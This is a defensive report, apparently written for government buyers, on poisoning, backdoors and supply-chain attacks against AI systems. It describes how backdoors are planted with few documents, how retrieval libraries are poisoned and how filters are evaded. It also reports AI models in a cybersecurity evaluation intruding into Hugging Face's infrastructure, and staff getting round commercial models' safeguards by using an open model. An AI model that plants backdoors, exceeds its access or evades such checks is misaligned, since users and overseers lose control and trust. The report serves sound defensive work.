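| Reach | Every agency that uses the model | Every assistant that searches the library, mostly on questions close to the document's subject |
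| Start | After the next training run, perhaps months later | As soon as the software indexes the document |
| Persistence | Stays in the parameters even if someone deletes the data | Lasts until someone removes or corrects the document |
| Removal | Retrain on clean data, or train further and test whether the behaviour fades | Delete the document, update the index and correct the decisions it affected |

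The planted document is much easier to remove than poisoned training data, which the agency usually cannot fix itself because only the supplier can retrain the general model. But the document can still do a lot of damage before it is removed. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such material can persist across queries and sessions, so every caseworker who asks about a change of address may get the same false rule.

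### The 250-document experiment

Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption they should be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each set.

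Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

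The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

One person could realistically write 250 documents. Some earlier work assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length. Because the number needed is nearly constant, larger training sets favour the attacker. The attacker has more places to plant text but needs no more of it, and the poisoned documents make up a smaller share of what an auditor must search.

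Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the benefits agency does itself. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 openly available models with 1% of their fine-tuning data poisoned. The most effective configuration of the attack worked more than 70% of the time on 11 of them, while scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most one percentage point. A contractor preparing 20,000 old letters for the agency would need to alter only 200 to reach 1%.

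The percentage of poisoned data still matters for some kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that random poisoning worsens a model's performance on ordinary text more as the poisoned share grows. Dilution with clean data can therefore limit general damage, but it did not prevent a backdoor in these experiments.

The figure of 250 documents may not apply to every attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and not a very harmful one, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model leak data. The largest model tested was also far smaller than leading models. In addition, the team placed the documents directly in the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters.

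It is also unclear how well such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared from one model and worked less than 30% of the time in the other. But this training targeted the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot target it so precisely.

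### More harmful backdoors in 2026

Follow-up experiments in 2026 tested behaviour much more dangerous than producing gibberish, though on smaller models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built AI agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the initial training data, then put the models through three stages of clean training. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

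The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. At least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts for the 4-billion-parameter agent, compared with 13.1% for the 600-million-parameter agent. The trigger was an ordinary folder name that mentioned a particular company, so a user's own request could activate the backdoor. When the trigger was a rare string instead, the larger agent's figure was only 10.5%. This measure overstates the attack's reliability on a single try, but an attacker gets many tries against an agent that handles thousands of requests.

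At that rate, the training data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, two thousand times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also did a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, after which the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts. This suggests that an attacker needs considerably more poisoned documents to make a model take harmful actions than to make it produce gibberish. The result doesn't establish a safe limit, because the team did not test the more effective trigger with so few documents.

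Whether larger models are more vulnerable is also uncertain. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to prefer one brand to another, for example Citroen to Renault. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, then removed more of this bias from the larger models. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the bias fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The results may differ because later training readily changes a general preference but seldom changes a response tied to a specific trigger. Neither experiment shows what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

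Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily attackers could poison training data through public comments on web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they scanned had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of targeted pages would add a poisoned document to the final dataset. An attacker who wanted 250 such documents would have to target roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated tools. The team simulated the posting instead of commenting on real sites, so it may have overestimated how many sites would accept the comments.

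At least one such attack has reportedly worked outside the laboratory. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025, and it ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

### Planted documents in a large library

In 2025, Zou and colleagues published an attack on retrieval called PoisonedRAG. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then writes passages that support the false answer and that the software will retrieve for that question. The review *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the same set-up with two collections of Wikipedia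 passages, one of about 2.7 million and the other of 5.2 million.

A large library offers little protection because the software ranks passages by how closely they match the question, so millions of passages about other subjects rank below the planted ones. The attacker still needs to be able to add documents and to predict the question. Questions to a benefits agency are easy to predict, since thousands of people ask how a change of address affects their payments. Adding a document to the library is harder, and the agency can make it harder still.

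### What a random audit can find

An auditor might try to find poison by inspecting a random sample. If a share p of the documents is bad, each document drawn has a probability of 1 − p of being clean. The chance that n independent draws are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bad document is:

P(find) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad document, a random sample must contain n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) documents, where p is the fraction that are bad. This is about 3/p when p is small. With 250 bad documents among 100 million, p is 0.0000025 and n is about 1.2 million. At a minute per document, inspecting them would take one person 20,000 hours, or about twelve years of work. The sample would contain only three of the 250 bad documents on average, so an auditor who detected the poisoning would still leave nearly all of them in the collection.

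This assumes that inspectors recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise only a proportion r, p becomes rp in the formula, and at r = 0.5 they must inspect about 2.4 million documents. Gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues used documents that read like ordinary technical notes. If inspectors recognised only 1% of these, they would still have an 8% chance of missing every bad document after reading all 100 million.

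Sampling is more useful for the agency's own data. If 90 of its 20,000 fine-tuning letters were poisoned, auditors would need to inspect about 660 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 1,300 if they recognised only half of the poisoned letters they read. Two people could do this in a week or so.

The agency should read the entire policy library. The sampling formula works only when the sample is a small part of the collection. If one of the 4,000 pages is false, an auditor has to read 3,800 to have a 95% chance of reaching it. At ten minutes a page, reading all of them would take about 670 hours. After that, staff would only need to read the changes, provided they could be sure they saw every one.

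### Controlled sources and provenance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance on protecting AI data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Most of the measures are already established in ordinary data security, and each leaves a gap that the next can partly fill.

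The agencies advise organisations to use authoritative sources where possible, and to avoid data collected from the open web if they lack the resources to check it. For the policy library, this would mean admitting only legislation, official circulars and pages from the agency's own policy unit. The library should exclude claimants' letters and the assistant's drafts, since a false rule in a draft could otherwise become a source for later answers. If the agency uses caseworkers' corrections for fine-tuning, it should protect them to the same security standards as training data, as NSA and its partners advise for user feedback.

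A source can become untrustworthy after someone has approved it. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users download. The agencies estimate that an effective attack of this kind costs about $60 to $1,000. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just beforehand and get false text into the published copy before volunteers correct it. The agencies cite an estimate that this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

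The agency can ask for a formal certificate that the training data for the supplier's model contained no known compromised material. This gives limited assurance, because a developer who has never found the 250 poisoned documents could sign it honestly.

*Provenance* is a checkable record of where data came from and who has changed it. NSA and its partners recommend keeping this record in a cryptographically signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. The record makes an audit far more efficient. Suppose it shows that 1 million of the 100 million documents came from pages with open comment sections. If all 250 bad documents are among them, an auditor needs to inspect only about 12,000 documents instead of 1.2 million. If one is bad, the auditor can use the record to find everything else from the same source.

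A complete provenance record can still mislead. If a criminal steals a policy officer's password and edits the page on changes of address, the record will correctly show the time, the account and the new wording, but investigators will start with the officer, who did not make the change. The record also cannot show that a document was false when it first arrived.

### Hashes, signatures and a second approver

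A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so the agency can detect an alteration by computing the hash again and comparing it with the original hash. NSA and its partners advise dataset curators to publish a hash for each item, and users to discard any download that doesn't match. This check stops the attack through expired web addresses, provided the curator computed the hash before the attacker replaced the content. Pages that change constantly have no fixed original to compare with.

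A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. The guidance says that the original data should be signed and that whoever changes it later should sign the revision. It also says to stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

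A valid signature shows whose key signed a document, but not that the contents are correct. If a policy officer misreads a regulation and signs a page with the wrong income limit, the signature will still be valid. It will also be valid if the officer is bribed to sign a false page or an intruder signs one with a stolen key. A signature on the original document also doesn't protect the search index, which may hold its own copy of each passage, so the agency would have to check that copy as well.

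An agency can reduce the risk from a single dishonest or compromised employee by having different people write and approve its reference pages. For example, one policy officer would draft the page on a new rule for changes of address, a second would check it against the regulation, and the indexing software would reject any page without both signatures. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend related precautions for training data, namely limiting the number of accounts with access, requiring multi-factor authentication and logging who signs in.

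Requiring two approvals gives much less protection if both depend on the same thing, because a single common-cause failure can then defeat both. For example, an administrator who can reset both officers' passwords can impersonate both. The second officer may also hurriedly approve forty pages without opening the regulation. An auditor could test for careless approval by arranging for someone to block a page before publication, then submitting that page with a deliberate error to see whether the approver catches it.

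### Filtering

Filters screen for suspicious content before it enters a training set or an answer. The NSA and its partners recommend removing statistical outliers and cleaning the data before every round of training, but they call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor". For example, Graf and colleagues found that about 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference they did not consider significant. The filters removed most of the poisoned pages only because they remove most pages of this kind.

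Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. A false rule about housing benefit, for example, reads like normal text, so the model can reword it without correcting it.

Filters for retrieval have a similar weakness. Several look for groups of suspiciously similar passages, since an attacker may write all the planted passages in much the same way. Chen and colleagues varied the style of their passages and used one to cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. Their attack matched or outperformed earlier ones in most configurations when tested against eight defences and an undefended system, and it improved most on them against filters that look for clusters or conflicts. An agency should therefore ask a supplier how a filter performs against adaptive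 attacks as well as against passages from an old test set.

The joint guidance of May 2025 suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned samples so that the model forgets them, provided the poisoned samples are few. That advice now looks weaker, because Souly and colleagues showed five months later that 250 poisoned documents could be enough to plant a backdoor, however much clean text surrounded them. Training on clean data after the poisoning did weaken some of their backdoors, so the order of training may matter more than the amount of clean data. But a backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues survived training on clean data, so agencies can't rely on this either. Searching for a backdoor in the finished model requires separate methods.

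### Versioned snapshots

A versioned snapshot is a dated copy of the data that nobody can change. If the agency stores one, with a hash, whenever it updates the policy library, staff can compare two versions and see every sentence that differs. They can also find which version the assistant searched when it gave a particular answer, and so which claimants may have received a wrong decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend backing up both the model and its training data so that an organisation can restore an unaffected copy and retrain, though they warn that this can take considerable resources.

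Snapshots don't show which version is clean. If the agency keeps 90 days of copies and an intruder altered the change-of-address page six months ago, every copy contains the false rule. Keeping older copies helps, but old fine-tuning letters contain personal details that the agency may have to delete. It could keep the hashes and the provenance record for longer than the letters themselves. It would then still have evidence of what changed, but couldn't use it to restore the original letters.

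## Checking models, software and hosting bought from suppliers

Other organisations built the claims assistant's model, software and machines, and the agency takes on any flaws in them, often without knowing how many organisations were involved. These flaws can make the assistant give harmful answers even if every letter and policy page it reads is genuine.

Suppose a company trains a general model and publishes it. A contractor fine-tunes a copy on old benefits letters, and an engineer compresses the result to run on cheaper hardware. The engineer uploads the compressed file to a private area of a model-sharing site, and the agency's IT staff download it. Open-source libraries load the file on a rented cloud server, whose chips depend on another company's firmware (low-level software built into hardware). The agency may have contracts with only two of these organisations.

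*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, divides the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware; computing infrastructure; the "AI core" of data, algorithms and model; deployment; and integration with users and other systems. It also describes "grey zones" where nobody clearly has control. For example, the tools that assemble software often fetch packages from public sites automatically, and different teams or vendors may maintain different steps.

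In a survey for the study, 14 of 18 respondents (78%) reported that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The respondents came from 13 organisations and were attending a workshop on the subject, so they were not a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie between 55% and 91%. Still, the finding fits the many gaps in the vendor field of the US federal inventory.

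### Why opening a model file can run code

A model file has to store billions of parameters and the information software needs to reassemble them. Python, the language of most AI software, has a general-purpose format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. Software loading the file follows these instructions, which can include calls to other functions on the machine. If an attacker adds an instruction, it runs as the file loads, with the permissions of whoever opened it. An employee could therefore expose the agency's passwords just by loading a model to try it out.

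The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), supply chain guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, calls this a model serialisation attack. Serialisation means packing a program's data into a file. The guidance cites 2025 research in which security checks still failed to flag malicious model files on popular sharing sites. An agency therefore shouldn't treat a file as safe just because the site scans its uploads.

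Safer formats leave out the instructions. A file in safetensors, a widely used format, lists the name, number type, size and position of each block of parameters, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. The Australian Signals Directorate says such formats rarely have significant downsides and advises organisations to use them where possible. If a supplier offers only an older format, staff can set the loading software to accept only the parameters (weights).

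A safe format such as safetensors removes the risk from code in the weights file, but it does not remove a backdoor in the weights. A backdoor is a pattern in the numbers, which the format preserves exactly, so the poisoned behaviour remains after a pickle file is converted to safetensors. The download may also include scripts that finish the installation or prepare text for the model, and these can run code whatever format the weights are in.

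Attackers can also hide ordinary malware in the weights, which antivirus software may not scan. A model with 7 billion parameters can hold 875 megabytes in the least significant bits of its parameters, and changing those bits would probably have little effect on its answers. In a safe format, the hidden material does nothing unless another program extracts and runs it. The Australian guidance suggests that compressing, pruning or fine-tuning a model can disrupt such material, though this often reduces the model's performance somewhat. Compression can also trigger hidden behaviour, so an agency that alters a model for safety has to test it again.

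### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs one of the main sites where developers share models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure earlier that week. MeriTalk reported that the intrusion came from AI models that OpenAI was testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

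Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. It had not yet established whether the intrusion had reached partner or customer data, and said it would contact anyone affected. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, or with Spaces, the applications users host on its site. It also checked its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean.

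The company fixed the weaknesses in its dataset-processing software, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys that let programs use an account, and to review recent activity.

Hugging Face published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company found no unauthorised code change or package had shipped, and no sign of bulk extraction from databases or writes to them on the machines it examined. Dubach warns against reading too much into this, because an intruder may have had the access needed to alter a package without using it, and data may have left by a route that the logs didn't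 cover.

The breach was less serious for governments than it could have been, because agencies that had downloaded public models had no evidence that anyone had changed them. An agency with private material on the site was in a worse position. If the contractor had stored the claims assistant's model there, the agency would have had to wait to learn whether anyone had copied it. Copying matters because a model fine-tuned on benefits letters can reveal personal details. The agency would also have had to find every token its staff and contractors had created, because an intruder who steals a token that permits uploads can replace the agency's model with another under the same name.

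A shared hub can spread a compromise much as a shared supplier can. If twenty departments automatically fetch the latest version of a model whenever their servers restart, one altered file could reach all of them within days. A department can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the version it tested and loading only that copy. It could also keep running the model during an outage at the hub, but it would have to decide for itself when to install a newer version.

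The company also relied on AI models to analyse the attack logs, a dependency that few organisations would think to list. Its staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on the company's own machines. Hugging Face now advises defenders to vet a model of this kind before an incident. Running it locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs on the organisation's own systems. An agency that follows this advice would need to check the emergency model as it would any other download.

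Nobody has reported that the breach spread into a government system. But former officials and security experts think that old systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI could open similar paths into federal networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*).

### FedRAMP's patching deadlines

The US Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for government use. On 23 July, its director, Pete Waterman, responded to the Hugging Face breach by saying that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies (Nextgov/FCW, *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out*, 2026). Some companies had objected that they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days (SC Media, *FedRAMP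 director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies*, 2026).

The rules Waterman was defending predated the breach. On 10 June CISA ordered federal agencies to prioritise security updates according to risk. Six days later FedRAMP (2026) brought forward its own new vulnerability rules from 1 June 2027 to 7 December 2026. A provider that is not ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, with notice to all agencies. After that date FedRAMP will revoke it. FedRAMP judged that the monthly scans most approved services had relied on were insufficient.

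FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets target times that depend on three things: how badly the flaw could affect an agency, whether attackers can probably exploit it, and whether they can reach it over the internet. They also depend on the class of certification. Class C is the closest to the old "moderate" level, and in November the AI company Perplexity became the first to reach it through the full version of a new, faster approval process (Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). For flaws with the highest impact rating, the targets are:

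| Class | Exploitable over the internet | Exploitable, but not over the internet | Unlikely to be exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| C | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| D | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |

These targets are looser than they look. Providers must adopt the rules, but each target is worded as something they "should" meet, and a partial fix that lowers the flaw's impact rating is enough to meet it. The time limit also starts only when the provider evaluates the flaw. A Class C provider should check representative samples of its machines every three days. If a serious flaw appears just after a check, the provider could leave it open for three days, plus the time needed to evaluate it, plus two more days, and still meet its targets. An agency can partly address this by writing firm deadlines into its own contract.

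Faster patching would also not have been enough at Hugging Face, since SC Media reports that the flaws were unknown. Patching deadlines help only once a flaw is known, and they are most useful in the days after a public announcement, when attackers can look for organisations that have not yet installed the fix. A FedRAMP certification concerns the cloud service, so a provider could patch every server within hours and still run a model with an undiscovered, and therefore unpatched, backdoor.

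### When the update is the attack

Software updates sometimes contain malicious code. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, attackers compromised a published AI library in 2024, and people who installed it also installed software that used their machines to mine cryptocurrency. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, whose software many governments used. They changed the code before the company signed it, so the update had a valid digital signature. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre cite this attack as a model for future attacks on AI supply chains.

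To reduce this risk, an agency's staff can record the exact version and hash of every library the claims assistant uses, keep approved copies on an internal server, and block the assistant's machines from downloading anything from public sites. They scan and test each new version before adding it to the server. Many organisations also wait a week or so before installing a routine release, hoping that someone else will find any malicious code first.

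This delay conflicts with FedRAMP's targets of two or four days. The agency can delay new features but put a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting through a short test the same day. The CrowdStrike failure is a reason to test even urgent fixes, and to install them on a few machines before the rest.

### Drawing up an AI bill of materials

All of these precautions require the agency to know what it is running. An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software inside an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which many suppliers already provide. For the claims assistant, part of the list might look like this:

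| Component | What the entry records | What the agency can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, version, release date | Whether the developer has published that version |
| Fine-tuned model | Base version, contractor, dataset identifier, hash | The hash of the file it received |
| Compressed file | Parent file's hash, conversion tool and settings | Whether repeating the conversion gives the same file |
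| Software libraries | Name, version, source, hash | All of it, by scanning the server |
| Cloud service | Provider, region, certification | The certification and contract |
| Processors | Manufacturer, model, firmware version | Only what the provider reports or the hardware attests |

The agency should make the list a condition of purchase and have the supplier generate it automatically with each new version, since a list typed by hand soon goes out of date. Staff then compare it with what they find on the server. If the server has a library that the list omits, either the supplier made a mistake or someone has added software, and both need investigation. A program also compares the list with new vulnerability notices every day.

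Having a central team hold the lists for all twenty agencies would help most in an incident like the Log4j disclosure. The team could search for a compromised library or model and know within minutes which systems to isolate. It could also see that four apparently unrelated products use the same base model.

Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recommend these lists as a defence against both backdoors and poisoned models. The lists probably help more after a problem is discovered than before. An entry can correctly name a dataset without revealing that it contains 250 poisoned documents. When someone finds those documents, the agency can tell at once whether its model was trained on that dataset.

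### Signing a model and rebuilding it

To sign a model, the supplier computes a hash for every file in the package, including the weights, scripts and settings, and signs the list of hashes. The agency obtains the supplier's public key separately, for example when the two sign their contract. The agency's software then verifies the signature, recomputes each hash and refuses to load the model if any check fails or if the package contains a file that isn't on the list.

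The agency needs to get the key by a separate route. If it downloaded the model, the hashes and the key from the same site, an intruder who controlled the site could replace all three and the check would still succeed. The agency should repeat the check each time the model loads, since somebody may have altered the file after it arrived.

Any conversion of a model changes the file and invalidates the supplier's signature. The engineer who compresses the model should sign the new version and record the hash of the original, so an auditor can trace it back to the base model. A valid signature gives no protection if an attacker altered the software before it was signed, as the SolarWinds case showed.

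A reproducible build helps with that earlier stage. The supplier provides the components and exact build instructions, a second team builds the product on separate machines, and the two teams compare hashes of the results. If an intruder has tampered with one build system, the hashes will differ. The two teams must not share build tools, because a compromised tool could make both produce the same bad file.

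The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this approach for models too, but it is harder to apply to training than to ordinary software. Training uses many processors, which may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Computers round after every addition, so the order can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1. After billions of additions, two training runs can end with slightly different parameters, and therefore completely different hashes, even if nobody has tampered with either. Retraining a large model would also cost far more than a benefits agency could justify.

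The agency can still ask for reproducibility where practical. Compressing a model usually takes hours at most, and should produce the same file each time if the software and settings are fixed. For fine-tuning, the contractor can record the dataset's hash, the starting model, the settings and the software versions. A second team can then repeat the run and check whether the two models behave alike, though similar behaviour is weaker evidence than identical hashes.

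### Isolated testing and contract terms

Before a new model or library reaches the live service, the agency should open it on a machine that has no internet connection, no real credentials and no claimants' records. Staff check whether it tries to contact another computer, read unrelated files or start other programs. They also run a fixed set of made-up claims through it and compare the answers with those of the current version. If the results are acceptable, they approve the file's hash, and the live service loads only a file that matches it.

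Malicious code may stay inactive during such a test, for instance by waiting a month, so the live machine also needs tight limits on its connections. The test must also come after the last change. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre describe an attack that uses malicious fine-tuning data on a model that has already passed its security checks. A certificate for the base model would still be genuine, but it would not cover the fine-tuned model the agency uses.

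Testing in isolation is impossible if the supplier offers the model only as a service over the internet. The agency never receives a file, and the supplier can change the model overnight. Here the contract has to do more of the work. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to put security requirements in contracts and set out which party is responsible for what. For the claims assistant, useful terms would include:

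- notice within 24 hours of a suspected breach, including one at a subcontractor
- fixed deadlines for patching, with a duty to report any that the supplier misses
- two weeks' notice of a new model version, and access to the old one while the agency tests
- an updated bill of materials with every release
- copies of the logs that investigators would need after an incident

The notice clause should cover accounts that contractors open on free services. An organisation that only downloads public models from a hub may have no contract with the hub, and so no right to be told about a breach. In July 2026, staff at such an organisation might have learned about the Hugging Face incident from the news.

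Contract terms rely on the supplier to notice the problem and admit it. A penalty for late notice encourages the supplier to report promptly, but a very large penalty for the breach itself may discourage it from looking closely. The agency could penalise concealment heavily and a breach reported on time more lightly.

### Checking what the machine is running

A contract and a signed file still don't prove that the cloud provider loaded that file. *Attestation* is cryptographic evidence of which software or model a machine is running. It usually works as follows:

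1. The agency records the hashes of the firmware, server software and model that it has approved.
2. As the server starts, a security processor hashes each component before it runs and stores the results where ordinary software cannot alter them.
3. The agency's checking program sends the server a random number. The security processor signs this number together with the hashes, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
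4. The program verifies the signature, the random number and the hashes. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old, honest answer.
5. If everything matches, the program releases the key that decrypts claimants' records. If not, the server receives no records.

Attestation can cover a model whose weights are secret, because a hash does not reveal a file's contents. A supplier could let an independent laboratory test the model and publish the hash of the tested version. The agency could then confirm that its requests go to that version without seeing the weights.

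Hardware remains a weak point. The hardware vulnerabilities listed by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre include altered firmware in controllers and flaws that let an intruder change a model's weights or results. They also warn that chips from unverified sources could bypass attestation. A compromised machine might then report the approved hashes while running something else.

Even honest hardware usually measures the model only when it loads. If the weights change in memory afterwards, the file on disk keeps its approved hash while the model gives different answers. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip from 0 to 1 or the reverse. A single flip can matter a great deal because of how computers store numbers. A parameter in the common 16-bit format has the value

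(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024)

where s is the sign bit, e is a five-bit exponent and m is a ten-bit fraction. A parameter of 0.5 has e = 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first of these five bits flips, e becomes 30 and the parameter becomes 32,768. One such error in a sensitive place could ruin the model's output.

Several precautions reduce this risk. Error-correcting memory repairs most single bit flips, and a dedicated server keeps other customers' programs away from the agency's memory. The server can also periodically recompute the hash of the weights in memory. Sending the model a few standard questions with known answers every hour would reveal general damage, though probably not a change that affected only certain inputs.

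It is unclear how much a benefits agency should spend on attestation. The Plexal and Oxford study drew its list of vulnerabilities from a workshop and does not estimate how often such attacks occur. An attacker who wants to change the assistant's behaviour would usually find it easier to steal a password or edit the policy library. Attestation is easier to justify where one server handles requests from many departments, because one altered model would affect them all.

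### Will suppliers disclose enough?

A reasonable objection to an AI bill of materials is that it will contain the least information about the components the agency most needs to understand. Developers of leading commercial models treat their training data and methods as trade secrets. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre acknowledge that organisations using such services may know little or nothing about how the model was built, what data it relies on or how the supplier maintains it. For example, the bill of materials for a claims assistant built on one of these models might fully describe forty minor libraries but include only one line about the model that performs nearly all of the assistant's work.

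The objection is right about prevention, because a product name and version number cannot help the agency judge whether the training data was poisoned. It is weaker for incident response. If the developer announces a serious flaw in version 5.1, the agency only needs to know whether it uses that version and which services depend on it. A supplier can disclose the base model, its version, the hosting provider and the main subcontractors without revealing its training methods.

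The lists must mark missing information explicitly. Suppose the central team searches the lists of twenty systems for a compromised model, but six suppliers have not named their base model. If those six lists omit the field, the team will count the systems as unaffected. If the field reads "not disclosed", the team will know to telephone the six suppliers that morning. The agency can also restrict a system because its supplier has not disclosed the model, for example by letting the system draft letters but not change case files.

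Governments have some power to obtain more disclosure from suppliers. FedRAMP's threat to revoke certifications shows that a large buyer can impose conditions on the whole market. In the Plexal and Oxford survey, 28% of respondents, though only five people, said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. A small agency buying alone may have no comparable alternative. Twenty agencies that put the same disclosure clause in their contracts would have a better chance of getting suppliers to agree to it.

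Suppliers are also right to worry that a complete list of components and versions would help an attacker choose a target. The agency can keep the list confidential and let an independent assessor examine the most sensitive details at the supplier's premises. The assessor could then report, for example, whether the supplier keeps provenance records for its training data, without publishing the records. The agency would still be relying on the assessor's judgement and the supplier's honesty, so it also needs to test the model's behaviour directly.

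## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

The benefits agency or its auditor can learn different things by testing a model, depending on what an attacker changed and how much of the model the tester can see.

### Degraded performance, slant and backdoors

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to detect because it lowers performance on ordinary tasks. Suppose the agency keeps 1,000 made-up claims with known answers. If the current claims assistant gets 900 right and a new version gets 860, the drop is probably not due to chance, and staff can refuse the update before anyone knows the cause.

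A subverted model may have a systematic slant, such as consistently favouring a foreign government. Because a slant doesn't depend on a trigger, testers can find it by asking about the sensitive subject many times. The agency could give its claims assistant 1,000 pairs of letters, identical within each pair except for the claimant's home town, and count how often the recommendation changes. Banerjee and Aarne warn that people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer on political subjects. This is less of a problem for a claims assistant, because benefits law settles many of the questions it handles.

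A backdoor is harder to find because it stays hidden until its trigger appears, and attackers can require two triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts security flaws only when it sees signs of American software together with the name of a particular organisation. A developer whose tests never include that name would see nothing wrong. In the long term, Banerjee and Aarne are most worried about "secret loyalties", where a model works for an attacker in many situations without any trigger and adapts to avoid detection.

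### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the trigger is one exact string of three tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible strings is

50,000³ = 125,000,000,000,000

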